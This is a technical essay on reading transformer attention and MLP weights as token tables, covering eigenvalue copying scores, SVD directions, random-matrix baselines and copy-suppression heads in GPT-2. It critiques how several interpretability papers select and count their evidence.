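The reason is that the head's effect is a product of two numbers. One is the attention that the destination pays to the source, and the other is the OV entry for the source and the output. No number depends on the destination and the output together. Say that "in" and "at" each give "keep" half of their attention, and that the row for "keep" has a 4 for "mind" and a 3 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

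| Current token | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2 | 1.5 |
| at | 2 | 1.5 |

Reducing the attention from "at" would shrink both numbers in its row by the same factor, so no setting of the head can favour "mind" after "in" and also favour "bay" after "at".

The number of unwanted pairs grows quickly. If a source word belongs to five phrases, each with its own destination and ending, the head raises all 25 combinations of destination and ending, but only five are right. An analyst who printed only those five would appear to have found a precise mechanism. Readers can tell the five from the other twenty only because they know English, since nothing in the tables distinguishes them.

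The rest of the model can partly compensate. The direct term D(c) can raise "bay" after "at" whether or not "keep" appeared. Other heads can help too, but the LessWrong post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that a model may have more skip-trigrams with the same source than it has heads. The model then can't give each skip-trigram its own head and may spread them over several, in which case no single head's table would show the whole mechanism.

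Elhage and colleagues think the bugs are probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, but they did not measure how much the bugs raise its prediction error. They describe the examples they print as slightly cherry-picked but very common. These examples show that unwanted pairs exist and why they must exist, but not how often they matter on real text.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

To get beyond examples, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" looks for one number that describes a whole OV table. It measures copying first because copying maps something to itself, which eigenvalues describe naturally.

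An eigenvector v of a table M is a set of token weights that the table multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue λ. With attended tokens as rows, vM = λv. If λ is positive, the tokens with positive weights in v together raise one another and lower those with negative weights, while the tokens with negative weights together raise one another and lower those with positive weights. The two groups might be plural and singular words, or the spellings of one word and everything else. If λ is negative, the pattern suppresses itself. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean that the table turns one pattern partly into another.

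The invented capitals table, in which France promotes Paris and Japan promotes Tokyo, has two nonzero eigenvalues, 4 and −2. The first belongs to the pattern that gives France and Paris a weight of 1 and Japan and Tokyo a weight of −1. Adding the table's first two rows and subtracting the last two gives (4, 4, −4, −4), which is this pattern times 4. This is copying at the level of countries, since words about France raise words about France. The second eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that gives each capital a weight of 2 and each country a weight of −1. It is negative because attending to countries raises capitals, which is the opposite of copying.

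The copying score combines the eigenvalues into one number:

score = Σλ_i / Σ|λ_i|.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, created TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models. Its tutorial gives this formula and calls it "a bit of a hack". The score is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive, and −1 if they are all real and negative. The imaginary parts of a complex pair cancel in the numerator but still add to the denominator, which pulls the score towards zero. For the capitals table, the score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.33.

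Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,257-by-50,257 table directly would be very slow, but the nonzero ones can be found from a much smaller matrix. The table is a product M = AB, where A = E W_V has 64 columns and B = W_O U has 64 rows. The reverse product BA is only 64 by 64 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If vAB = λv with λ not zero, then multiplying both sides on the right by A gives (vA)BA = λ(vA), so vA is an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalues of M, at least 50,193 of them, are zero and don't affect the score.

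Every token in the vocabulary contributes to each entry of the small matrix, so the score covers the whole vocabulary without requiring the full table. TransformerLens can compute it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a few seconds. Its tutorial also computes the score from W_OV alone, without the embeddings. The two versions correlate highly across heads, but the tutorial does not explain the outliers, so a claim that a head "copies" can depend on which matrix the analyst used.

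### What a random head would score

A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues compared their tables with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution and whose eigenvalues mathematicians understand well. The match isn't exact because an OV table is a product of several matrices, so they also checked their own models with randomly initialized weights. The eigenvalues appeared to follow the Ginibre pattern.

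For a 64-by-64 Ginibre matrix, the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, because the numerator adds 64 independent diagonal entries that mostly cancel, while the denominator adds 64 magnitudes that can't. The highest score among 144 such matrices should be only about 0.06. Real embeddings are less uniform than this calculation assumes, which would probably widen the spread, but searching many heads for a high score still produces far less inflation than searching for striking pairs.

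Elhage and colleagues reported that 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model they examined appeared to be "significantly copying". The phrase describes a histogram of scores, not the result of a significance test. They add that the count holds only if one trusts the statistic, and that it agrees with their reading of the tables. The trained heads clearly differ from heads with random weights, but it is less clear that "copying" is always the right name for what they learned.

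### A perfect score for a token that lowers itself

Elhage and colleagues warn that a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still map some tokens to a decrease in their own logit. Two tokens are enough to show this. The table below uses their layout, with attended tokens as columns:

| Output token | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, since they add up to the sum of the diagonal, −1 + 4 = 3, and multiply to the determinant, (−1)(4) − (−2)(3) = 2. The copying score is therefore 3/3 = 1, the maximum, even though the head lowers A by 1 and raises B by 3 when it attends to A.

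This happens because the two eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction, about 11 degrees apart. Token A is (1, 0), which equals three times the first eigenvector minus the second. The table leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the subtracted part, so the result overshoots to (−1, 3). If the table were symmetric, its eigenvectors would be at right angles and positive eigenvalues would rule this out, but an OV table need not be symmetric.

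The layout matters because, with attended tokens as rows, the same numbers would mean that attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and B's by 2, which makes A more likely relative to B. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so an analyst might first subtract the average from each attended token's list. The columns above then become (−2, 2) and (−3, 3). The eigenvalues become 0 and 1, the score is still 1, and attending to A still lowers A's logit, so the counterexample still holds.

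A milder version of this occurs in a trained model. *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, another LessWrong post, describes a small character-level model trained on Nietzsche's writings. One of its 24 heads had a copying score of 0.615, while the next highest score was 0.35. When this head attended to a character, it often raised that character's logit, but when it attended to a closing bracket, it lowered the bracket's logit.

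One hypothesis in the post was that the head had learned the grammar of brackets, since attending to an opening bracket also raised the closing bracket's logit. But on a handful of hand-written prompts, the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not it still needed closing. An earlier hypothesis, that the head matched quotation marks, failed a similar test. Both hypotheses came from a few suggestive entries in the OV table, and both failed when checked against where the head attended.

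### The diagonal, the trace and the top-k

Elhage and colleagues discuss other ways to define a copying table. One uses the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit and which they found to be mostly positive. Another uses the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal. A third measures how often a randomly chosen token raises its own logit more than any other, or at least has its own logit among the k it raises most. A k greater than 1 allows for near-copies that differ only in a space or a capital.

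These measures can disagree sharply. Consider a head that copies only grammatical number, in a vocabulary of "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs". Attending to either plural adds 1 to both plurals and subtracts 1 from both singulars, and attending to a singular does the reverse. The table below compares this head with the earlier examples:

| Measure | Capitals table | Tokens A and B | Number head |
|---|---|---|---|
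| Eigenvalue score | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens that raise themselves | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Tokens alone at the top of their own list | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The number head copies perfectly by the first three measures, but "cats" raises "dogs" as much as it raises itself. With thousands of plurals in the vocabulary, "cats" would seldom stand out in its own list. Elhage and colleagues saw something like this in slightly larger models, where some heads passed on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. They considered this copying in a meaningful sense, which is one reason they found copying hard to define.

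The paper presents the agreement between its different measures on its heads as somewhat reassuring, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The numerator of the copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues, which always equals the trace, or the sum of the diagonal. A head with a positive score must therefore have a positive average on its diagonal. Only the share of tokens that raise their own logits and the top-k count could have disagreed with the score, and the share is still closely related to the average.

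The trace alone is a poor substitute for the others. A few tokens with long vectors can dominate it, because each diagonal entry scales with the lengths of both the token's embedding and its unembedding. If one diagonal entry is 10 and four others are -1, the trace is 6, although four of the five tokens suppress themselves. The post on the Nietzsche model divides each diagonal entry by the lengths of the two vectors, which is a reasonable precaution.

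Counting tokens along the diagonal has the advantage of giving a fraction of a known total. McDougall and colleagues later did this for a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the tokens it attends to. Other researchers have used the top-k version on shorter lists. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) checks whether a keyword from a prompt is among a head's top five outputs and reports the percentage of keywords that pass. This percentage describes only the chosen prompts, so it can be high even if the head does nothing similar for the rest of the vocabulary.

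### One score under several names

Later papers describe the eigenvalue test inconsistently. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls it the number of positive real eigenvalues, while *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, calls it the proportion of eigenvalues that are positive. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives the same formula as TransformerLens but labels it the "fraction of positive eigenvalues".

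The difference is large enough to change a conclusion. Adhikari reports that one head's QK matrix has an eigenvalue of about −5.2 and a complex pair at about 2.3 ± 1.6i. The formula gives (−5.2 + 4.6)/(5.2 + 5.6), or −0.06, which is the value the paper prints. A fraction of eigenvalues can't be negative. It would be 2/3 here if it counted eigenvalues with a positive real part, and 0 if it counted only positive real eigenvalues. A reader comparing copying scores across papers should first check which formula each paper uses.

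*ReDeEP* replaces the eigenvalues with an estimate based on the trace, arguing that eigenvalues of large matrices take a lot of computation. The 64-by-64 shortcut already avoids most of that computation. The paper refines its estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which places each eigenvalue in a disc around one of the diagonal entries. The radius of each disc is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. With 50,256 other entries, the discs will usually be too wide to show whether any eigenvalue is positive.

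### Whether a copying table predicts copying

Adhikari's models have a vocabulary of only six names and two markers, so an OV table has 64 entries and the paper can print all of them instead of selecting examples. The models are given two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and must predict the other name.

A model with a single head learned an almost ideal copying table, in which each name strongly raised its own logit and slightly lowered the others. The model still failed the task because the head attended about equally to both names, so it copied both and gave each a probability of about 0.5. A second head in the same layer brought accuracy to 100%. The failed model's OV table was accurate and complete, but an analyst also needed the attention pattern to predict what the model would do.

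Elhage and colleagues made a more direct connection to behaviour in two-layer models. They proposed that some heads, which they called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This requires an OV table that copies and a part of the QK computation that matches a token with itself, so both should have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads in their model scored close to the maximum for positive eigenvalues on both.

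The authors considered whether this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their unusually strong connection to a head in the first layer. They argued that a strong connection gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. This is a good answer, since reversing the sign of every entry in a matrix would reverse the signs of its eigenvalues without changing its overall size. They later discovered that a software bug had made their measure of connection strength respond especially strongly to induction heads. The heads were therefore a less neutral sample than the authors had thought, but the measure still contained no information about sign.

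They also tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads attended to the tokens that the theory predicted. This is stronger evidence than another set of well-chosen skip-trigrams, because the pattern was stated before the text was generated.

In a follow-up on larger models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the same group measured copying by running each model on test sequences and recording how much each head raised the relevant logits. This method accounts for attention and earlier layers, which the OV table omits, but the result depends on the test text. The group mistakenly left out the token that normally marks the start of a text, and some heads that did match earlier text on real data got unusually low scores. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that attended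 as induction heads do but had negative copying scores, which they listed as unexplained.

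## GPT-2 medium read by hand: chosen heads and singular vectors

A year after Elhage and colleagues read their small models, Dar and colleagues applied the same multiplication to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP. They computed an OV table for each of the 384 heads and looked at the largest entries. They printed enough of their results for a reader to reconstruct part of the selection.

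### Twelve heads out of 384

The paper explains the choice of heads in one sentence: "As there are only 384 heads, we manually choose a few heads". The appendix gives the top 50 pairs for twelve heads of GPT-2 medium, under headings such as gender, geography and British spelling. It doesn't report how many of the other 372 heads looked as good.

All twelve heads come from layers 12 to 21, in the second half of the network. Twelve heads drawn at random would all come from that half less than once in 4,000 tries. Later layers are closer to the output vocabulary, and their tables may well be easier to read, but a reader who took the twelve as typical would overestimate how readable the early layers' tables are.

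Eight of the twelve lists leave out pairs in which a token maps to itself. Dar and colleagues disclose this with an asterisk, but the filter removes evidence that a head copies tokens. An unfiltered list for a head in GPT-2 large begins with "interviewer" to "interviewer" and "lectures" to "lectures". The filter also lets near-copies through. One geography list pairs "India" with "Mumbai" and "Chennai" with "Mumbai", each in both directions. Loose copying would produce such pairs because similarity between embeddings is symmetric, whereas a head that mapped countries to their cities would favour one direction.

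The three lists from GPT-2 small use a different filter. They keep only pairs in which both tokens occur in a collection of film reviews, which tends to remove the odd fragments that make a list look bad.

The lists don't fully match their headings. The list for head 14 in layer 12, under "Related Words", has 16 pairs out of 50 with no evident connection, such as "chart" to "EY" and "independence" to "skelet". The other 34 are mostly synonyms or forms of the same word, far more than a search through noise would find even if 1% of all pairs looked related. But 20 of the 34 come from four word families (dying, testifying, dictating and prevailing), so there are many fewer than 34 independent successes.

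Another list shows how a label can be broadened to fit its examples. The pairs include "G" to "vernment", for "government", and "W" to "nesday", for "Wednesday". The top pair is "R" to "senal", for "arsenal", which begins with an A. The printed description is "first letter/consonant of the word and last token of the word", and the word "consonant" seems to have been included to cover this pair. About a dozen of the 50 pairs contain "senal", making this exception the most frequent case in the list.

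The lists are complete, so a reader can count the failures in each one. The lists show that some heads in the upper half of GPT-2 medium link related words, but they don't show what share of heads do so or how much of any head's vocabulary fits its label.

### Whether the top of a list represents the whole

Dar and colleagues tested, for single vectors, the assumption that the top entries in such lists can stand for all 50,257. A model repeatedly takes the dot product of a stream vector x and a weight vector y. To express this in terms of tokens, an analyst converts each vector into a list of 50,257 scores and takes the dot product of the two lists. The result matches the original exactly only if one conversion uses the embedding matrix and the other uses its pseudo-inverse, a matrix that undoes it.

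People read only the top of each list, though, so Dar and colleagues kept the k largest scores in both lists, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the dot product still tracked the true one. They call a conversion that passes this test a keep-k robust inverse. With 300 random vectors and k = 1,000, the pseudo-inverse scored only 0.10 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using the embedding matrix for both conversions scored 0.83. The pseudo-inverse is exact only when every entry is kept. Dar and colleagues say they use the embedding matrix throughout because, although it is never exact, it loses less when most entries are removed.

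The result is useful, but it doesn't justify relying on the lists of pairs. Keeping 1,000 of a vector's 50,257 scores retains 2% of them, while keeping 50 of 2.5 billion pairs retains two in every hundred million. A good score in this test shows that the top of a list preserves some of the vector's numerical information, whatever the tokens are. It can't show that a vector has a theme, because the vectors tested were pure noise.

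### Feed-forward pairs and the measured evidence

The selection rule for MLPs was more explicit. Each hidden unit of an MLP has a key, which determines what activates it, and a value, which it adds to the stream when active. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 such pairs. Dar and colleagues converted each key and value into its top 100 tokens, kept the pairs whose two lists overlapped by at least 15%, and printed a random sample of them. The examples have themes such as media, months and organs.

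Drawing at random rules out hand-picking within the set, but the set contains only about 5% of all pairs, and the examples are not evidence about the other 95%. The rule for entering the set also favours themes, because two lists with many tokens in common are likely to be about the same thing. Two unrelated lists of 100 would share 0.2 tokens on average, so roughly 4,900 pairs passing this threshold is well above the number expected from independent lists, even if spelling variants and tokens with long vectors account for some of the overlap.

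Some of the paper's measurements don't depend on anyone reading a list. Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 tokens of each key with those of its own value and those of a value shuffled in from elsewhere in the same layer. Keys overlapped more with their own values. The same held for the matching columns and rows of the matrices W_V and W_O, and of W_Q and W_K. Shuffling within the layer is a good control because it keeps the tokens that appear in every list and breaks only the pairing.

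They also ran the model on 60 film reviews. At each position, they pooled the top-100 token lists of the most active parameter vectors in a layer and measured how much of the residual stream's top 100 the pool covered. The pool covered more of the top 100 from its own position than from a randomly chosen position or text. The active weights therefore carry some information about the model's state. But the test only compares lists of tokens, so it doesn't check whether a head's name, such as "gender", is accurate.

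Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to testing a prediction. They trained the top three layers of GPT-2 small to judge whether film reviews were positive, then converted the weight changes into tokens. Randomly sampled changes often gave words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for queries, keys and attention values, and for the MLP keys, but not for the MLP values or the attention output matrix. Those last two write to the residual stream, so they are the weights one would most expect to be readable in the output vocabulary.

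Dar and colleagues also compared the layers of BERT models trained from different random seeds. After they converted the weights into tokens, layers with the same number tended to match. The raw weights showed no visible pattern, which is unsurprising because separately trained models don't share coordinates. The matches after conversion suggest that the vocabulary provides some shared coordinates. Using the vocabulary to join the lower layers of one GPT-2 model to the upper layers of another was less reliable. Three of eleven attempts reached about 70% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%.

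### Splitting a matrix into singular directions

One problem with reading individual columns of an attention head is that they aren't unique. Multiply W_V on the right by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix, multiply W_O on the left by its inverse, and the head does exactly the same thing as before, though every column and its token list may have changed. The singular value decomposition (SVD) offers a standard choice. It writes a head's OV matrix as

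W_OV = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

The u vectors are unit length and at right angles to one another, as are the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive and sorted from largest to smallest. For a stream x, the head computes the component of x along each u, multiplies it by the corresponding σ, and writes that amount of the matching v. Multiplying v by the unembedding gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a list that a person can read.

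The invented capitals table, in which France promotes Paris and Japan promotes Tokyo, splits neatly:

| Singular value | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4.47 | France and Japan | raises Paris and Tokyo, lowers France and Japan |
| 4 | French words against Japanese words | raises French words, lowers Japanese words |

An analyst would find a capitals direction and a French direction. The sign of each is arbitrary, because reversing both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so the French direction could equally be called a Japanese direction. Each direction therefore gives two lists, one from each end, and the analyst has two chances to find a theme. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two signs as separate features. Counted this way, the top three directions from each of four matrices per head give 12,288 features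 in a model with 512 heads.

Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied this method to GPT-2 in a 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. They called earlier headline results "quite cherrypicked" and tried to estimate how many directions made sense. In the later blocks, they judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions interpretable. They also labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours and acknowledged that some heads had no clear theme.

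Reporting a proportion of a known total improves on showing a few chosen heads, but the proportion still depends on a person's judgement. Six hours for 960 lists allows 22.5 seconds per list, which is enough to notice a theme but not to check whether tokens further down the list fit it or whether obvious members of the theme are missing. The proportion would also depend on how strict the threshold is, since a list with five related tokens out of twenty would pass a lenient threshold but fail a strict one.

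As a control, Millidge and Black put a matrix of Gaussian random numbers through the same steps and did not get comparable clusters. This shows that the unembedding does not turn every direction into a theme. The random lists would still contain some pairs and triples of similar words because of spelling variants, but seldom twenty words on one subject. A stricter control would mix random lists with real ones and have someone label them without knowing which were which.

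*Traveling Words* (2023) supports the difference between early and late layers in a separate reading of GPT-2 small. It found no interpretable heads in the first layer and just one in layer 5, which concerned politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last, nine of the twelve heads seemed interpretable, including one whose directions mostly concerned jobs or industries. The paper notes that Millidge and Black read only the output vectors v, and it also reads the input vectors u. The output list alone can't support a label such as "maps countries to capitals" because it shows only half of the mapping.

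### GPT-3 as a labeller

Hand labelling is slow, so Millidge and Black also gave the lists to OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. They showed it some worked examples and asked it to name the theme of each new list. Its answers depended on the mix of examples, especially how many had no theme, and it tended to name a theme even when a list had none. They tried to counter this with a verifier, a further prompt in which the model checked a proposed label against the list.

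A labeller with this bias can report themes in a high percentage of lists even when many have none. If 40% of lists have a theme and the labeller always finds it, but also invents one for half of the rest, it will report 70%. The verifier may catch some invented themes, but a model that invented a theme when labelling may also accept it when verifying. Running the labeller on lists from a Gaussian matrix would measure the bias directly.

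The hand labels and the GPT-3 labels also disagreed about how the interpretability of singular vectors changed as the singular values decreased. This matters more than a disagreement about the average, because it makes it hard to say whether a large singular value indicates that a direction is meaningful.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* bases its explanations on running text instead of token lists. It scans 5 million tokens, generates an explanation from the 16 passages that activate a direction most, and scores the explanation on 28 examples, of which 8 activate the direction and 20 don't. An explanation can fail this test, but a scorer that always answered "not active" would be right 71% of the time, so plain accuracy would need to be compared with that baseline.

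### When two directions are almost equally strong

In the comments on the post, readers objected that the directions might be unstable. SVD identifies a direction only if its singular value differs from the others. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions gives an equally valid decomposition.

The capitals table has two nearly equal singular values, 4.47 and 4. If they were equal, the decomposition could return either the capitals and French directions or their sum and difference. The sum raises Paris far more than any other token and lowers Japan most. The difference does the same for Tokyo and France. An analyst who saw the second pair would report a Paris direction and a Tokyo direction for the same head, without mentioning capitals or nationality.

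When two singular values are close but not equal, their directions are well defined but sensitive to small changes in the matrix. With values of 4.47 and 4, a change to the matrix equal to about 5% of the larger value can turn both directions by 22.5 degrees. If the gap shrank to 0.05, a change of about 0.6% would be enough. Further training, or a different way of handling biases and normalization, could easily change a matrix by that much. For instance, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) folds the biases into each matrix before decomposing it, so its directions may not match those from the bare weights.

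Arbitrary rotation mixes themes, so it should make lists less coherent, and 70–80% coherent lists would be surprising if most directions were arbitrary mixtures. The objection therefore doesn't explain the coherent lists, but it does undermine other conclusions. An unreadable list may be a mixture of two readable ones, a head's "third direction" may have no counterpart in a retrained model, and the number of themes counted per head depends on the rotation.

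One way around the problem is to use the subspace that a group of directions spans instead of single directions. Rotating the directions within that subspace changes neither the subspace nor the length of each token's projection onto it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads using these subspaces. The drawback is that one token list for a whole head will usually mix several themes.

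### Themes that were already in the embeddings

Another objection in the comments is harder to answer. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so a coherent cluster may reflect word statistics rather than anything particular to the head.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies SVD to the unembedding matrix alone and finds coherent groups of tokens in three models. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant groups are English spellings from before the nineteenth century. A head that merely wrote along the main directions of the unembedding would show the same themes, and an analyst might mistakenly conclude that the head specializes in old spellings.

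The Gaussian control doesn't test for this, because a trained matrix would be expected to line up with the strongest directions of the embeddings and a random one would not. A stricter control would draw random directions that favour the embeddings' main directions as strongly as the trained head does. If the token lists from these directions were as coherent as the head's, the theme would come from the vocabulary rather than the head.

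The weights may themselves encode word statistics. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives approximations to a transformer's weight matrices from the leading terms of the training gradient. These approximations combine a few statistics of the training text, such as how often one token follows another and how often tokens occur together in longer contexts. The approximation to the value matrix, for example, is a product of context statistics and next-token statistics. On this account, a head that raises the score of "Mumbai" after attending to "India" does so because the two words occur together in text, and it does affect the prediction. The objection then applies more to giving the head a grand name than to the list itself.

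Shuffling the partners helps separate the two possibilities, since themes that come only from the embeddings would be as strong in shuffled pairs as in matched ones. Dar and colleagues compared matched and shuffled partners for the columns and rows of W_V and W_O, and their results went against that explanation. The same shuffle could also test the singular directions u and v, though plain copying would pass it too.

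### A null model for singular values

Random matrix theory offers a baseline that requires no reading. If an m-by-n matrix, with m no larger than n, has independent random entries with standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes its singular values when the matrix is large. Nearly all of them fall between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m).

For a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with s = 1, the range is 0 to 64. A singular value clearly above 64 is evidence that training produced it.

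*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this law with the weights of BERT, Llama-8B and Pythia-410m, which has the same width and depth as GPT-2 medium. Query matrices had large outliers in all three models. In the tenth block of Pythia and Llama, the key and value matrices also had large outliers, while the attention output matrix stayed within the random range.

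They then checked whether the outliers were related to the data. For each singular vector, they found the best match among the main directions of variation in the layer's input. In one BERT matrix, the matches for outliers exceeded 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the same direction. Chance alone would give about 0.12 for the best of 768 comparisons. Matches were considerably lower inside the random range. Removing singular values from outside that range hurt BERT and Pythia most.

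Some of these regions were at the bottom of the spectrum, where values were below the law's lower bound. An analyst who reads only the directions with the largest singular values would miss them.

The law also helps explain the instability problem. A head's share of the output matrix in GPT-2 medium is 64 by 1,024. If it were random with s = 1, its 64 singular values would lie between 24 and 40, with an average gap of 0.25, or less than 1% of a typical value. A small change can therefore rotate the directions whose singular values fall inside the random range, while an outlier far from its neighbours has a stable direction. An analyst could reasonably read only the directions of such outliers.

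The abstract of the conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* describes random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis", which is a little strong for reading token tables. Shuffling a table's token labels leaves its singular values unchanged, so a head that maps countries to capitals could have the same spectrum as one that maps countries to vegetables. A matrix with a random-looking spectrum may also be useful if other matrices have adapted to it, as could be the case for the attention output. And the law applies to a single matrix of independent entries, not to a product such as W_V W_O, so an analyst would have to simulate random products for comparison.

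### From a readable direction to its effect

Millidge and Black partly checked their readings against the model's behaviour by deleting single directions from the weights. The logits of tokens related to the direction's theme changed more than those of unrelated tokens. In the last layers this result is almost guaranteed, because the direction's token list consists of the tokens whose logits it changes most on its direct path to the output. In earlier layers the deletion does test the reading, because later layers can transform what the direction writes.

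Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how the match varies with depth in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They cut each weight matrix into blocks of columns, applied SVD to each block, and added the resulting output directions to the stream while the model read up to eight short texts. They then compared the average change in the logits with the change that the unembedding predicts. The figures below are rank correlations across the vocabulary, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

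| Layers | MLP output directions | Attention output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–24 | 0.07 to 0.69 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, the token list for an MLP direction predicts almost nothing about what the direction does. In the last layer, the prediction is good because only the final normalization and the unembedding follow the MLP. Attention directions in that layer still pass through an MLP, which probably explains their lower correlation. For most of the network the correlation is moderate at best, so a readable list from a middle layer is only a hypothesis about the direction's effect.

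These correlations are more informative than the paper's headline result, which is that all 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed its tests. A direction could pass if its predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.05 or shared two of their top twenty tokens, and the first six layers were exempt from this test. The program also tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. Manvi and Tajreen did compare their directions with random ones, which accounted for almost none of the matrices' output on real text. The trained directions from the attention output accounted for roughly 15–38% in the layers listed. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that the directions have names a person would recognize.

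Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply the idea to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family. They split the weight matrices into what they call detector–effector units, each with a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input and a coupled vector that the unit writes. They calculate each unit's direct causal contribution to the model's predictions on text, so an analyst can rank units by that contribution before reading any token lists. Choosing units this way avoids selecting them for readability, but the labels still come from a reader who may see themes too easily. They report that the method is orders of magnitude faster than training a separate model such as a sparse autoencoder. At that speed, an analyst could repeat the whole search on a few hundred randomized copies of the weights.

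## Counting over the whole vocabulary: copy-suppression and successor heads

A list of striking pairs doesn't show how much of the vocabulary a label covers. McDougall and colleagues measured this for one head in GPT-2 small by checking every row of its table. The head is L10H7, in the eleventh layer (researchers number layers and heads from zero). They say it performs copy suppression, which means that when the model is about to repeat a token from earlier in the text, the head lowers that token's score.

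The copy-suppression paper opens with the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", which has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". If this account is right, the head's OV table should show that attending to a token lowers that same token's logit, and its QK table should show that the head attends most to whatever token the model is currently predicting.

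### A count over 50,257 rows

McDougall and colleagues used the OV table with the first MLP included, MLP₀(E) W_OV U. They print its transpose, so their columns are rows here. The diagonal entry in the row for "love" is what the head adds to the logit of "love" when it attends fully to that token.

For 84.70% of tokens (about 42,570 rows), the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its row. In a table of independent noise, this would be true of about ten rows (0.02%). For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry is in the lowest 5% of its row. This criterion is much easier to meet, since 5% of a row is about 2,500 tokens, but only about 570 tokens fail it.

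If the paper had instead printed twenty tokens that the head suppresses, readers couldn't have told whether the head suppresses the whole vocabulary or almost nothing else, and noise alone would have produced half of those examples. The count distinguishes these cases because nobody selected the rows and the tokens that the head doesn't suppress stay in the denominator. A random sample of 100 rows would also have worked, usually giving a share within about 7 percentage points of the true one.

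The count measures how much of the vocabulary fits the pattern, not how many independent pieces of evidence support it. If the head writes back a negated copy of whatever part of its input identifies the token, that one rule makes nearly every diagonal entry negative.

In the QK table, McDougall and colleagues let each row stand for a token the model is predicting, using that token's unembedding vector as the query input. The largest entry was on the diagonal in 95.72% of rows, so the head attends most to an earlier copy of the predicted token. Noise is a poor comparison here because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely matched similar vectors might also have its largest entries on the diagonal. The researchers therefore repeated the count with the first MLP's output as both the query and key input, and the diagonal stood out much less.

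They also ran the QK count on every head of GPT-2 medium and compared the results with how the heads behave in the indirect-object task. In this task, a model reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it should predict the other. Some heads make the right name less likely. The two heads that stood out most in the count were among the three with the strongest effect of this kind, so these two could be found from the weights alone.

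### Common words and rare words count the same

McDougall and colleagues list the 28 tokens that L10H7 suppresses least, and nearly all are function words such as "of", "the", "in", "to", "a" and "that". One reason may be that these words have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 small, which makes it hard for their diagonal entries to rank among the most negative. L10H7 may also have less to suppress, because seeing "the" once hardly makes another "the" more likely.

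Those 28 tokens make up 0.06% of the vocabulary but a large part of any English text. Let s(t) be 1 if token t passes the test and 0 if it fails, and let p(t) be the token's share of running text. There are then two ways to average over a vocabulary of V tokens:

token-equal share = (1/V) Σ s(t)

frequency-weighted share = Σ p(t) s(t)

Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, give the frequency of "the" in very large English corpora as about 5.9% and that of "isotropy" as about 0.0000035%. The token-equal share weights both words at 0.002%. Suppose the 28 function words make up a fifth of running text. A head that suppressed every token in the vocabulary except these would have a token-equal share of 99.94% and a frequency-weighted share of 80%.

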